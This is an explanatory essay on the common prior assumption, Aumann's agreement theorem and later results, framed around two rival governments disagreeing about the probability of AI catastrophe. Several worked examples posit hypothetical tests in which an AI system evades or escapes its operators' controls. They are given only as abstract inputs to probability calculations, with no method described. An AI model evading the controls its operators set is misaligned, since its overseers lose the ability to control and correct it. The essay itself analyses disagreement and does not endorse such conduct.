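# Different priors about AI catastrophe: the Harsanyi doctrine and games between rival AI powers

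## What is a common prior, and what does the Harsanyi doctrine claim?

The common prior assumption is standard in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Under this assumption, rational players all start from the same probabilities and disagree only because one has seen something another has not. Economists also call it the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics.

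Suppose two rival governments have read the same reports on advanced AI. Government A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and Government B puts it at 5%. An AI catastrophe here means a disaster from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it, that harms every power no matter which one built the system. If the doctrine is right and both governments are rational and sincere, at least one must know something that isn't in the reports. If the doctrine is wrong, they could disagree indefinitely even though neither is hiding anything or making a mistake. This example treats each government as a single player with one probability estimate, which is a simplification that game theory needs.

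### Bayes' rule

A prior is the set of probabilities a player holds before taking a given body of evidence into account, and a posterior is what the player holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The arithmetic is easier in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

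The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose both governments now read a new report on a test in which an AI system evaded its operators' controls. Both judge this result four times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Government A's odds of catastrophe go from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%, and Government B's go from 1:19 to 4:19, about 17%. Neither has made an error, but the gap between their probabilities has widened from 25 percentage points to about 46. A's odds are still just over eight times B's, because both governments multiplied their odds by four.

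A probability is a prior or a posterior only relative to some piece of evidence. The 30% and the 5% are priors relative to the new report and posteriors relative to everything the governments had read earlier. The Harsanyi doctrine is about the earliest priors, the probabilities a player would hold before learning anything that other players have not learned.

### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi started from a practical problem. Game theory in the early 1960s dealt almost entirely with games of complete information, in which every player knows the rules and everybody's payoffs, but real adversaries seldom know all this. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) uses two firms in a price war as its main example, and also mentions an army that does not know how many guns the other side has. Harsanyi was also a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament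 Agency from 1966 to 1968, according to the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*.

Government A's best choice depends on what it believes about B's payoffs, such as how B weighs winning a race against the risk of disaster. It also depends on A's second-order belief (what A believes about B's beliefs), on what A believes B believes about A's beliefs, and so on without end. This regress is difficult to model because writing it down would require an infinite sequence of probability distributions, each over the distributions in the layer below.

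Harsanyi's solution was to combine everything private about a player (payoffs, resources, beliefs) into one package and call each possible package a "type". Each player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the other's. The theorist then imagines that a lottery picks the types before play begins, and that every player knows the lottery's odds, which Harsanyi called the basic probability distribution. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, compares a type to a hand in poker. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but they all know the deck and the rules, and game theory could already analyze poker.

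A small example shows what the lottery does. Let each government be one of two types, alarmed or calm about AI, and let the lottery have these odds:

| | B alarmed | B calm |
|---|---|---|
| **A alarmed** | 30% | 20% |
| **A calm** | 10% | 40% |

An alarmed Government A knows it is in the top row, so it gives a 60% chance (30 out of 50) to B's being alarmed as well. A calm A gives that 20%. Reading down the columns instead, an alarmed B gives a 75% chance to A's being alarmed, and a calm B gives it one third. Harsanyi called beliefs "consistent" when a single lottery can produce all of them in this way. In symbols, if c₁ and c₂ are the two players' types, R₁ and R₂ their beliefs and R* the lottery, then

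R₁(c₂ | c₁) = R*(c₂ | c₁) and R₂(c₁ | c₂) = R*(c₁ | c₂).

A common prior restricts which beliefs the two sides can hold together. In the example, any three of the four conditional beliefs fix the fourth. If B, when calm, thought there was a 50% chance that A was alarmed, and the other three beliefs stayed the same, no lottery would fit all four. The beliefs would be inconsistent, even though each is unremarkable on its own.

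The lottery that chooses the governments is hypothetical. Harsanyi used it to describe how things would look to an outside observer who knew everything the players know in common but none of their private information. The common prior is that observer's opinion, and neither government need ever have held it.

Harsanyi allowed for inconsistent beliefs. The 1967 paper mentions a version of the model, suggested by the German economist Reinhard Selten, that treats every type as a separate player and works even without a common lottery. The last instalment, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), recommends consistent models "in the absence of special reasons to the contrary" and then extends the theory to games in which beliefs are inconsistent. Rivalry between governments facing an unprecedented technology might be such a special reason.

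### The formal statement

Most later work uses the vocabulary of states instead of types. Bonanno (2015), an open textbook, shows how to convert between the two, so the choice doesn't matter.

The set-up comes from Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, and has three ingredients:

- A set Ω of states of the world. A state is a complete description of everything relevant, including who has learned what.
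- For each player i, an information partition, which divides Ω into groups of states that the player cannot tell apart. If the true state is ω, player i learns only which group contains it. Call that group Pᵢ(ω).
- A probability measure p on Ω, the same one for every player.

Player i's posterior for an event E, when the true state is ω, is then

p(E ∩ Pᵢ(ω)) / p(Pᵢ(ω)),

which is Bayes' rule again: of all the probability in the group the player has not excluded, it is the share that falls inside E. The common prior assumption is that one measure p generates every player's beliefs by this formula. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, adds the condition that p gives every group in every partition a probability above zero, since otherwise the formula would divide by zero.

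The mathematics does not require the prior p to be common. As Hanson (2006) notes, the standard model gives each player its own prior, and some models make these the same while others let them differ. Lipman's simplest example of differing priors has two states and two players who cannot tell the states apart. One player gives the first state a probability of 2/3, the other gives it 1/3, and no information in the model could account for the difference. Beliefs that no single prior could have produced are called non-common priors.

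Theorists mostly assume a common prior. Lipman writes that virtually all of game theory and information economics uses the assumption. More than twenty years later, *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) still finds it predominant in research on whether games of incomplete information have equilibria. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities.

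The Harsanyi doctrine is a claim about rationality that is meant to justify assuming a common prior. Aumann, who credits it to Harsanyi, says that differences in subjective probabilities should be traced entirely to differences in information, and that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. This claim is disputed, and the formalism does not require it.

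### Four things that could lie behind 30% and 5%

Two governments with a common prior can still disagree because they have different information. Suppose both started with a 10% probability of catastrophe, and that each has run a classified test in addition to seeing the shared reports. A's test comes out alarming 54% of the time if a catastrophe is on the way and 14% of the time if not. It came out alarming, so A's probability rose to 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.126) = 30%. B's test comes out reassuring 45% of the time if a catastrophe is on the way and 95% of the time if not. It came out reassuring, so B's probability fell to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.855) = 5%. If the two swapped results and believed each other, and if the tests' errors were independent, both would arrive at about 17%.

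**Different priors.** Suppose there are no secret tests, and both governments have seen the same evidence and give it the same likelihood ratio, say four. Then A's prior must have been about 10% and B's about 1%. Neither has new evidence to give the other. Further evidence that both read alike will move both probabilities, but A's odds will remain about eight times B's, however much arrives. If the evidence is strong enough, both probabilities will end up near 0 or near 100%, and the gap in percentage points will close.

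**Different readings of the same evidence.** A and B both began at 10% and read the same report, about an AI system that tried to evade controls and failed. A takes it as a warning and gives it a likelihood ratio of nearly four. B takes it as a sign that the controls work and gives it a ratio of about one half. A ends at 30% and B at 5%. More reports of the same kind would drive them further apart.

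This third case does not fit neatly into the formal model. In the model, a state describes the evidence as well as the catastrophe, so the measure p already contains every likelihood ratio. Two players who read a report differently without error therefore have different priors in the full sense, even though both said 10% beforehand. Otherwise, at least one of them has made a mistake. Aumann acknowledged that even people who respect each other's judgement may suspect each other of systematic biases, and the psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. A government that has invested heavily in AI might do this, and so might one that is losing the race.

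Perhaps each government states its number for effect and doesn't believe it. A government that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to talk the danger up, and one that means to keep building has a motive to talk it down. The theory allows this sort of disagreement. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Cowen and Hanson’s “Are Disagreements Honest?” summarizes the theoretical case* (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson specify that the theory rules out *honest* disagreement.

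The right remedy for the same two numbers therefore depends on the case. Joint testing and sharing intelligence are a good remedy in the first. They may do little in the second, and could backfire in the third if each side interprets the new material in its old way. They don't help in the fourth, because the governments may already agree and have reasons not to admit it. Real governments could easily be in several of these positions at once, which makes the problem harder to diagnose.

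### Common knowledge

Applying the theory to rivals who are aware of their disagreement requires the concept of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than both players knowing it.

Aumann's paper has an example small enough to check by hand. There are four equally likely states. For each one, the table shows the group of states each government cannot tell apart and the probability of catastrophe it calculates.

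| State | Catastrophe? | A's group | A's figure | B's group | B's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | yes | α, β | 1/2 | α, β, γ | 1/3 |
| β | no | α, β | 1/2 | α, β, γ | 1/3 |
| γ | no | γ, δ | 1/2 | α, β, γ | 1/3 |
| δ | yes | γ, δ | 1/2 | δ | 1 |

Let the true state be α. Government A knows only that the state is α or β, and B's figure is 1/3 in both, so A knows B's figure. Government B knows only that the state is α, β or γ, and A's figure is 1/2 in all three, so B knows A's figure. But B cannot rule out γ, and if the state were γ, A could not rule out δ, where B is certain of catastrophe. B therefore does not know whether A knows B's figure, so the two figures are not common knowledge.

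The general test starts from the true state, adds every state that either player cannot tell apart from it, then adds every state that either cannot tell apart from those, and continues until there are no more to add. An event is common knowledge if it holds in every state in the resulting set. Here the set contains all four states. A's figure is common knowledge because it is 1/2 in each of them, but B's is not, because δ makes it vary between states.

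The distinction matters in practice for governments. If each side's intelligence service secretly learns the other's internal estimate, both sides know the two numbers, but neither can be sure what the other knows. If the two leaders state their estimates face to face and believe each other, the numbers become common knowledge. Aumann's theorem, by which players with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors, applies only when those posteriors are common knowledge.

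## Why can rivals with the same prior not knowingly disagree?

In 1976 Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have completely different information and neither knows what the other's information is. So if Governments A and B started from the same prior and applied Bayes' rule correctly, their posteriors of 30% and 5% cannot both be common knowledge between them.

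### The proof

The proof takes a few lines. Aumann published it with "some diffidence", since the result is mathematically trivial once the framework exists.

Let M be the set of states we get from the test for common knowledge described above, and call each group in a government's information partition a cell. The test never splits a cell, so M is made up of whole cells of A's partition, and also of whole cells of B's.

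If A's figure is common knowledge, it is the same number q in every one of A's cells inside M. The probability of catastrophe given M is the average of A's figures over those cells, weighted by how probable each cell is:

p(catastrophe | M) = Σ p(catastrophe | cell) × p(cell | M) = q.

The average of identical numbers is that number, so p(catastrophe | M) = q. If B's figure is r throughout M, the same argument with B's cells gives p(catastrophe | M) = r. Both share the prior p, so q = r. Leifer and Duarte (2022) state in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that every player's posterior equals the prior probability conditional on the commonly known event, and they show that this result still holds when quantum theory or a more general theory replaces ordinary probability.

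The four-state example from the previous section illustrates this averaging. M contains all four states, and the probability of catastrophe in M is 1/2. A assigns catastrophe a probability of 1/2 in both of its cells. B assigns 1/3 in a cell with three quarters of the probability and 1 in a cell with the remaining quarter, which also averages to 1/2. B can assign 1/3 in one cell only because it would assign a higher probability in another cell in M.

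The common prior matters only in the last step. If the governments have different priors p₁ and p₂, the same averaging gives q = p₁(catastrophe | M) and r = p₂(catastrophe | M), which can differ. Two leaders with different priors could tell each other their estimates of 30% and 5%, believe each other completely, and keep those estimates.

### Exchanging estimates

Aumann's theorem assumes that the players' posteriors are already common knowledge and doesn't explain how they become so. Aumann suggested that players could make them common knowledge by repeatedly stating and revising them. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that this process always ends in agreement if the players have a common prior and finite information partitions.

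In a small example, there are nine equally likely states, and the next AI system escapes control only in states 3 and 4. Government A learns from its tests whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Government B learns from its tests whether the state is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The true state is 1, so the system will not escape. The governments take turns announcing the probability of escape, and each knows how the other's tests divide the states.

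| Step | Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 |
| 2 | B: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1–4 |
| 3 | A: 1/3 | 4 | 1–3 |
| 4 | B: 1/3 | none | 1–3 |

The last column gives the states that someone who had heard only the announcements would still consider possible.

1. A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and the system escapes in one of the three. A would also have said 1/3 if its tests had pointed to 4–6, but it would have said 0 for 7–9.
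2. B knows that the state is in 1–4, and the system escapes in two of the four. If B's tests had pointed to 5–8, A's announcement would have left B with 5 and 6, and B would have said 0.
3. A repeats 1/3, which looks like no news at all. But if the state were 4, A would have started with 4–6, B's announcement would have eliminated 5 and 6, and A would now be certain of an escape. Since A did not say 1, the state is not 4.
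4. B is left with 1, 2 and 3, and comes down to 1/3.

Neither government has shown the other a single test result. B changed its estimate because A did not change its own.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through the same example with simultaneous announcements. The two sides announce 1/3 and 1/2, repeat those figures once, and then agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that for any number n, there is a case in which both players repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. So even if two governments have restated the same positions for years, their priors may not differ.

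The governments can agree without being right, since both end up assigning a probability of 1/3 to an escape that will not happen. They can also agree without pooling their evidence. In another of Liang's examples, adapted here to AI, each government runs one test with two equally likely results, and the system escapes exactly when the two results match. Each government's own result leaves its probability of escape at 1/2. Both announce 1/2, so they agree immediately and learn nothing. If they had shown each other their results, they would have known whether the system would escape.

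Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes the players in one step to the probability they would have reached by sharing all their information. This is because two different cells almost never give exactly the same probability, so an exact probability identifies the cell behind it. The result offers little reassurance about governments, because they are unlikely to announce probabilities to many decimal places, and a phrase like "a serious risk" is consistent with a great many cells.

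Aumann's own illustration also shows that people can't always tell from a probability how much evidence is behind it. Two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and says 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, both move to 1/2 when they hear each other's figures. But someone who had seen three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may reasonably give more weight to their own figure, and one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. Further exchanges will still bring them together, because their common prior also covers how many tosses each was likely to get. Similarly, a government that hears its rival put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% can't tell whether that estimate is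 based on one test or a hundred.

Rational people who share some evidence can still disagree. Governments A and B could both have read every public report and still start the exchange with estimates of 1/3 and 1/2, without either making an error, because each also has its own tests. The theorem requires the estimates to be common knowledge, but it doesn't require shared evidence. The governments in the nine-state example agreed without sharing any test results, while governments with different priors could share all their evidence and still disagree.

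### Nearly common knowledge

Strict common knowledge is hard to achieve. Suppose two governments, A and B, can communicate only over a line that occasionally loses a message. A sends its estimate, B confirms receipt, A confirms the confirmation, and so on. The sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, however many confirmations came before it. If the theorem failed completely whenever common knowledge was slightly imperfect, it would have little bearing on governments.

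*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces knowledge with confident belief. A player "p-believes" something if they give it a probability of at least p. Something is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. The paper proves that if players with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1996) halves the bound to 1 − p and shows that it cannot be reduced further.

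If p is 95%, the two estimates can be at most five percentage points apart. Estimates of 30% and 5% are 25 points apart, so two governments with a common prior can hold them only if p is 75% or less.

Neeman's example shows how a gap of this size arises. There are three possible states, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the system escapes in the first two. A cannot tell the first state from the second, and B cannot tell the second from the third. In the second state, A is therefore certain that the system will escape, while B puts the probability at 60/80, or 75%. This is the only state in which they hold these two estimates, and each government assigns a 75% probability to being in it. The gap between their estimates is 25 points, equal to the bound.

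How far apart the two governments can be depends on how confident they are at every level of knowledge about each other's figures. They could know each other's figures, know that they know them, and so on for a hundred levels, and still be far apart if there was substantial doubt at the next level. In the nine-state example, each government knows the other's figure before anyone speaks, and A knows that B knows A's. But B gives a one in four chance to state 4, where A would not know B's figure, and that doubt is enough to sustain a gap of about 17 points.

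Later work has extended the bound. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, generalize it to beliefs that are not ordinary probabilities. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use a different measure of how close two people are to common knowledge and again find that people close to it cannot disagree substantially. Their results also cover noisy communication. Hellman (2013), in *Almost Common Priors*, shows that players whose priors differ only a little cannot knowingly disagree by much.

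### How many messages does it take?

A process that is certain to end might still take longer than anyone has. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began with the conjecture that this was why honest, rational people disagree, and ended up proving nearly the opposite. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, considers two people with a common prior who take turns stating their estimates. They will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

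1 / (δε²)

messages. To come within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, they need at most 64 messages. Coming within 10 points with a probability of 90% takes at most 1,000, and within 5 points with a probability of 95% at most 8,000. These are upper limits, and many conversations would be much shorter.

Surprisingly, the formula does not depend on how much the two people know. Two governments with vast classified archives need no more messages than two people with a page of notes each. This is because estimates tend to spread out towards 0 and 1 as people learn more. While a disagreement larger than ε has a probability of at least δ, each message raises the average square of the estimates by more than δε². That average can never exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

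The messages can also be very short. In a second version, each person says only whether their estimate is above, below or close to what an outside listener would now believe. The number of messages grows at the same rate as in the first version, but with a larger constant. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends this work to conversations where each side reveals only the action it would take.

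The calculations are harder than the communication. Aaronson gives a procedure by which people with limited computing power could imitate the ideal exchange, but the time it needs grows exponentially as the permitted gap between their estimates shrinks, and he calls it impractical. Better procedures may exist.

A more serious limitation for rivals is that the probability of success, 1 − δ, is calculated from the prior they share, so each must *expect* to reach agreement before the conversation starts. Aaronson illustrates this with a result due to Robin Hanson. Suppose B says 5%, and A, after taking that into account, replies 30%. A should then expect B's next estimate to be 30% on average. It might be 20% or 40%, but A should not be able to predict which side of 30% it will be. Hardly any negotiator would expect this of an adversary. A government that predicts its rival will barely change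 its estimate is already assuming that one of the theorem's conditions fails.

### Do the conditions hold between two governments?

Start with honesty. In the nine-state exchange, A's second announcement of 1/3 ruled out state 4 only because A would have said 1 in that state. A real government that had just become certain of a disaster might well keep quiet about it, to avoid a panic or to hide a weakness. Let x be the probability, in B's view, that A would have gone on saying 1/3 in state 4. After A's second announcement, B's estimate is

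(1 + x) / (3 + x).

If x is 0, B's estimate falls to 1/3 as before. If x is 1/2, it falls only to about 43%. If x is 1, it stays at 1/2, since A's words carry no information. A is telling the truth throughout, and the gap remains because B can't be sure of that.

The same arithmetic applies to doubts about rationality if x is now the probability that A's analysts, in state 4, would have failed to see what B's announcement implied. This worry seems reasonable, because the inference at step 3 is easy to miss even with nine states and a table. Each side also has to trust that the other's analysts are free of the systematic biases that Aumann mentioned.

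The estimates must also be common knowledge, or close to it. A government may keep its estimate secret, or have several agencies with different estimates and no official figure. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as a country releasing aerosols to cool the planet. They point out that the obstacles to sharing data can also prevent honest estimates from becoming common knowledge. A joint declaration that AI could be dangerous would make the governments' agreement on that point common knowledge, but if a government with an estimate of 5% and one with an estimate of 30% would both sign it, neither would learn much about the other's estimate.

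Dishonesty, mistrust and secrecy can each sustain a disagreement between governments that have a common prior, but at least one side is then unsure what the other really believes, or what it would believe if it reasoned correctly. Making their statements more credible should therefore reduce the disagreement, and inspections or a long record of accurate disclosure might do this.

None of this would resolve a disagreement that came from different priors. Bostrom and colleagues consider the assumption of identical priors especially problematic in practical disputes, and the theorem can't settle whether governments share a prior or whether they ought to. Lasting disagreement shows only that at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed, not which one. Related theorems about betting and trade give a sharper test. When rivals guard their secrets and have reasons to mislead each other, honesty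 and common knowledge will probably fail first, so their disagreement alone is weak evidence that their priors differ.

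## Is it rational for two governments to start from different priors?

Suppose Governments A and B meet every condition of Aumann's theorem except perhaps the common prior, yet A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and B puts it at 5%. In the standard model their priors must then differ, and theorists dispute whether this makes either government irrational. Each government's beliefs are internally consistent, so an argument that either is irrational must rest on something else. Probably the best such argument, from Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), concerns how each government came to have its prior.

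### Savage and personal probability

Most economists take their theory of rational belief from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* appeared in 1954. Savage laid down axioms that a person's preferences among possible acts should satisfy. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, using their own probabilities and their own utility function. Frahm (2018) points out in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* that this approach does not try to explain how rational decision-makers reach their conclusions. Two governments can therefore both satisfy every axiom even if Government A puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% and Government B puts it at 5%.

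Savage was stricter than this suggests. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, points to one of Savage's axioms, under which, roughly, the probability of an event must not depend on the prize attached to it. A government that thought a catastrophe less likely because it expected to profit from the technology would violate this axiom. Savage wrote that his view left no room for optimism or pessimism in a person's judgement, and that he would welcome any criteria of reasonableness he had overlooked.

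Aumann thinks Savage might have welcomed the common prior into his system as an axiom. The axiom could say that, if rationality is common knowledge, risk-averse people with exactly the same information never bet against each other. Aumann admits this is speculation, since Savage was dead by then and, as far as Aumann knew, had never dealt formally with more than one decision-maker at a time.

### Why tastes may differ and beliefs may not

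Savage derived utilities and probabilities separately for each person, but economists usually let only the utilities differ. Aumann asked why in 1987, and Morris asked again in 1995 in almost the same words. Aumann's answer is that tastes are inherently personal and probabilities are not. People try to make unbiased estimates and criticize each other for wishful thinking, but there is no such thing as an unbiased taste. A president can sensibly ask a scientist how likely an AI system is to escape control, but it would be odd to ask how much the president ought to mind.

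This shows that an estimate can be biased, but not that only one estimate is unbiased. Two advisers with no stake in the answer might still give the president different estimates.

Aumann also defends the common prior assumption on practical grounds, because game theory predicts much less without it. He describes a two-player game in which each player has a single optimal strategy. Rational players with a common prior will use those strategies, but if their priors differ, both could ignore them and each expect to win 3 points, even though whatever one player wins the other loses. Some economists worry that once priors can differ, a theorist can explain anything by choosing the right ones.

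That worry seems exaggerated. Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, defines a distance between two players' priors for whatever quantity they are estimating. If their estimates are common knowledge, the gap between the estimates equals that distance, so the priors still limit what can happen even when they differ. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, argues that letting probabilities differ is no more arbitrary than letting tastes differ, which economists do all the time.

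Behaviour alone may not reveal whether two governments differ in their priors or their utilities. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the loss at 10 units has an expected loss of 3 units, and so does one whose figures are 5% and 60 units. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson discusses the suggestion that theorists can therefore always assume a common prior, as long as they let utilities vary enough. He replies that they could equally well assume different priors, and that people mean different things when they call an outcome unlikely and when they call it unimportant. The distinction matters for governments because more research on AI might change a figure of 5%, but it would do little to change how large a loss a government thinks a catastrophe would be.

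### An earlier stage that never happened

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, attacks the common prior assumption by asking what the "prior" stage is supposed to be. If it was an actual time when the players had the same information, before they learned different things, nothing guarantees that they would have assigned the same probabilities. It is also hard to say when that time was for the United States and China. Hellman notes the objection that no such time ever existed for anyone, because people receive different sensory data from birth and filter it in their own ways.

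Alternatively, there may have been no earlier time, and the players have only their present beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs. The theorist then adds extra states to the model to represent these layers of belief. Gul argues that in this case the prior stage is meaningless, and that nobody can say what accepting a common prior would mean.

Aumann published a reply the same year. According to Hédoin, Aumann accepts that the earlier stage will usually be hypothetical but denies that this matters, since axiomatic arguments often depend on situations that never existed. Aumann assumes that players who learn over time have the same probabilities when they have the same information, and that they all update by Bayes' rule. It follows that they have a common prior. If they seem to have started with different probabilities on some actual date, they must already have had different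 information by then, and the theorist can imagine an earlier stage when they had the same information.

This answers the complaint that the earlier stage has to be real. It doesn't show that the doctrine is true, because Aumann's first assumption is the doctrine itself. Hédoin calls the defence tautological. Aumann also wrote that he knew of no evidence or argument that players could knowingly hold different priors, and the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay have asked what such a difference could be. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample, because people with the same information seem to disagree openly when they bet.

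*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) seems to me to give a better answer to Gul, illustrated with one of Gul's own examples.

 Adapted to AI, the example runs as follows. Government A knows whether its new system can evade controls. Government B doesn't know, and gives this a probability of either 40% or 50%. Whatever the truth about the system, A thinks B is equally likely to hold either figure. All of this is common knowledge. Now take a contract with these payments:

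| | B's figure is 40% | B's figure is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **System can evade controls** | 0 | 22 |
| **System cannot** | 20 | 2 |

A always values the contract at 11, the average of the two payments in the row it knows to be the true one. B always values it at 12, because it expects 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 if its probability of evasion is 40%, and 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 if it is 50%. The governments therefore knowingly disagree about the contract, even though B's probability of evasion is not common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring prove that two players' beliefs fit a common prior, in a weak sense that they define, exactly when there is no quantity they knowingly disagree about in this way. The common prior assumption is then a claim about the governments' present beliefs, and is meaningful even if there was never an earlier stage. The result does not settle whether rational governments have to satisfy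 the assumption.

In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) reach a conclusion close to Gul's, that a common prior in the sense of an actual probability distribution is not necessarily meaningful.

### Where priors come from

Hanson's argument starts from what each government believes about the origin of its own prior, and doesn't require that the governments ever agreed. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back. So the origin of a prior can give a person reason to distrust it.

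The standard model cannot represent this thought, because every player in it knows everyone's prior for certain. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary position in which a player doesn't yet know who will get which prior. He calls the player's beliefs in that position a pre-prior, and he lets different players have different ones. His main condition, pre-rationality, is that a player's actual prior should equal its pre-prior updated on the news of who got which prior. If Government A's pre-prior is q_A and the two governments' priors are p_A and p_B, then

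q_A(catastrophe | p_A, p_B) = p_A(catastrophe).

Suppose A considers two ways its history with B could have gone. In the actual history, A ended up with a prior of 30% and B with one of 5%. In the swapped history, their priors were reversed.

1. A's prior in the actual history is 30%, so its pre-prior must make catastrophe 30% likely given that history.
2. A's prior in the swapped history would have been 5%, so its pre-prior must make catastrophe 5% likely given that one.
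3. A must therefore believe that catastrophe is six times as likely in a world where A is the alarmed government as in a world where B is.
4. If A thinks instead that a swap would have had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is, the two figures must be equal, and A cannot keep a prior that differs from B's.

B has to believe the reverse, that catastrophe is less likely in a world where B is the calm government. Each government must think that its own prior is correlated with the truth, and that its rival's prior adds no information once it knows its own.

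Hanson imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They can't attribute the disagreement to ordinary genetic inheritance, because that process works the same way for both of them and is unrelated to the size of the universe. He thinks the same problem arises for attitudes that people pick up from their culture, which is probably the closer comparison for governments. Suppose A is alarmed about AI because of a history of industrial accidents, and B is calm because new technology made it rich. Few people would think that AI's future danger influenced either history.

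Under Hanson's argument, two governments can have different priors if each believes that its own history made it the better judge. Real governments may well believe this, but Hanson says they need some basis for that belief.

A critic would reject pre-rationality. No government was ever in the imaginary position, and Hanson himself calls the beliefs held there counterfactual. It isn't obvious that a government must have such beliefs, or that its actual prior has to match them. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a sympathetic essay, calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right".

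A's reasoning would also be circular. To judge whether its history produced an accurate prior, A has to estimate how dangerous AI is, and it can only do this with the prior it has. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about priors in general: the ones we judge likely to lead to the truth are those that coincide with our own. Two careful governments could therefore each conclude that its own prior had the better origin, but this is a weak justification, since the victim of the brain probe could reason the same way.

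Another way to reconcile the doctrine with A's and B's estimates is to define "information" broadly. In the abstract of *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann allows it to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. A and B then had different information from the start, so the doctrine permits their estimates of 30% and 5%. But it would also permit almost any other disagreement. Hanson insists that differences in information belong in the players' information partitions, not in their priors. If A's industrial accidents are evidence about AI, A can tell B about them, and B should take them into account.

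### One rational estimate or several?

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about individuals. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence makes only one attitude to a proposition fully rational. Permissivists think that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, gives a Bayesian version of uniqueness that is very close to the Harsanyi doctrine. In this version, there is a single prior, and fully rational people always have the confidence they would get by updating it on their evidence.

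The main argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence about AI permits any estimate between 5% and 30%. A government could then pick a number from that range at random and be no less rational than if it had relied on its analysts. A permissivist can answer that each government reaches its particular figure by applying its own standards for weighing evidence. But one can then ask where those standards came from, which raises Hanson's problem again.

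The main argument for permissivism is that people can do everything right and still disagree. Lederman describes scientists who have exchanged views for decades and jurors who have sincerely debated a verdict through a long trial. It seems harsh to call any of them irrational. Morris made a similar argument against the common prior in 1995. He argued that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that rules this out will fail to explain important features of the world.

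Lederman thinks a defender of uniqueness can accept these cases. Aumann's proof assumes that the players have common knowledge of *which* prior they share, while the doctrine implies only that they share one. Lederman constructs examples in which people share a prior without having common knowledge of which one it is, and their posteriors differ even though those posteriors are common knowledge. So even if only one prior is rational and both governments use it, they might still knowingly disagree.

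A weaker form of uniqueness applies only to particular groups and subjects. For example, scientists with the same training may share a prior about their own field. American and Chinese researchers who have read the same papers could have the same prior about how often a safety test will fail, while their governments have different priors about whether humans will keep control of AI. Hédoin cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who thinks common priors come from a common culture. If Gintis is right, a common prior is a less natural assumption for rival governments than for members of one community.

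### An event with no past frequency

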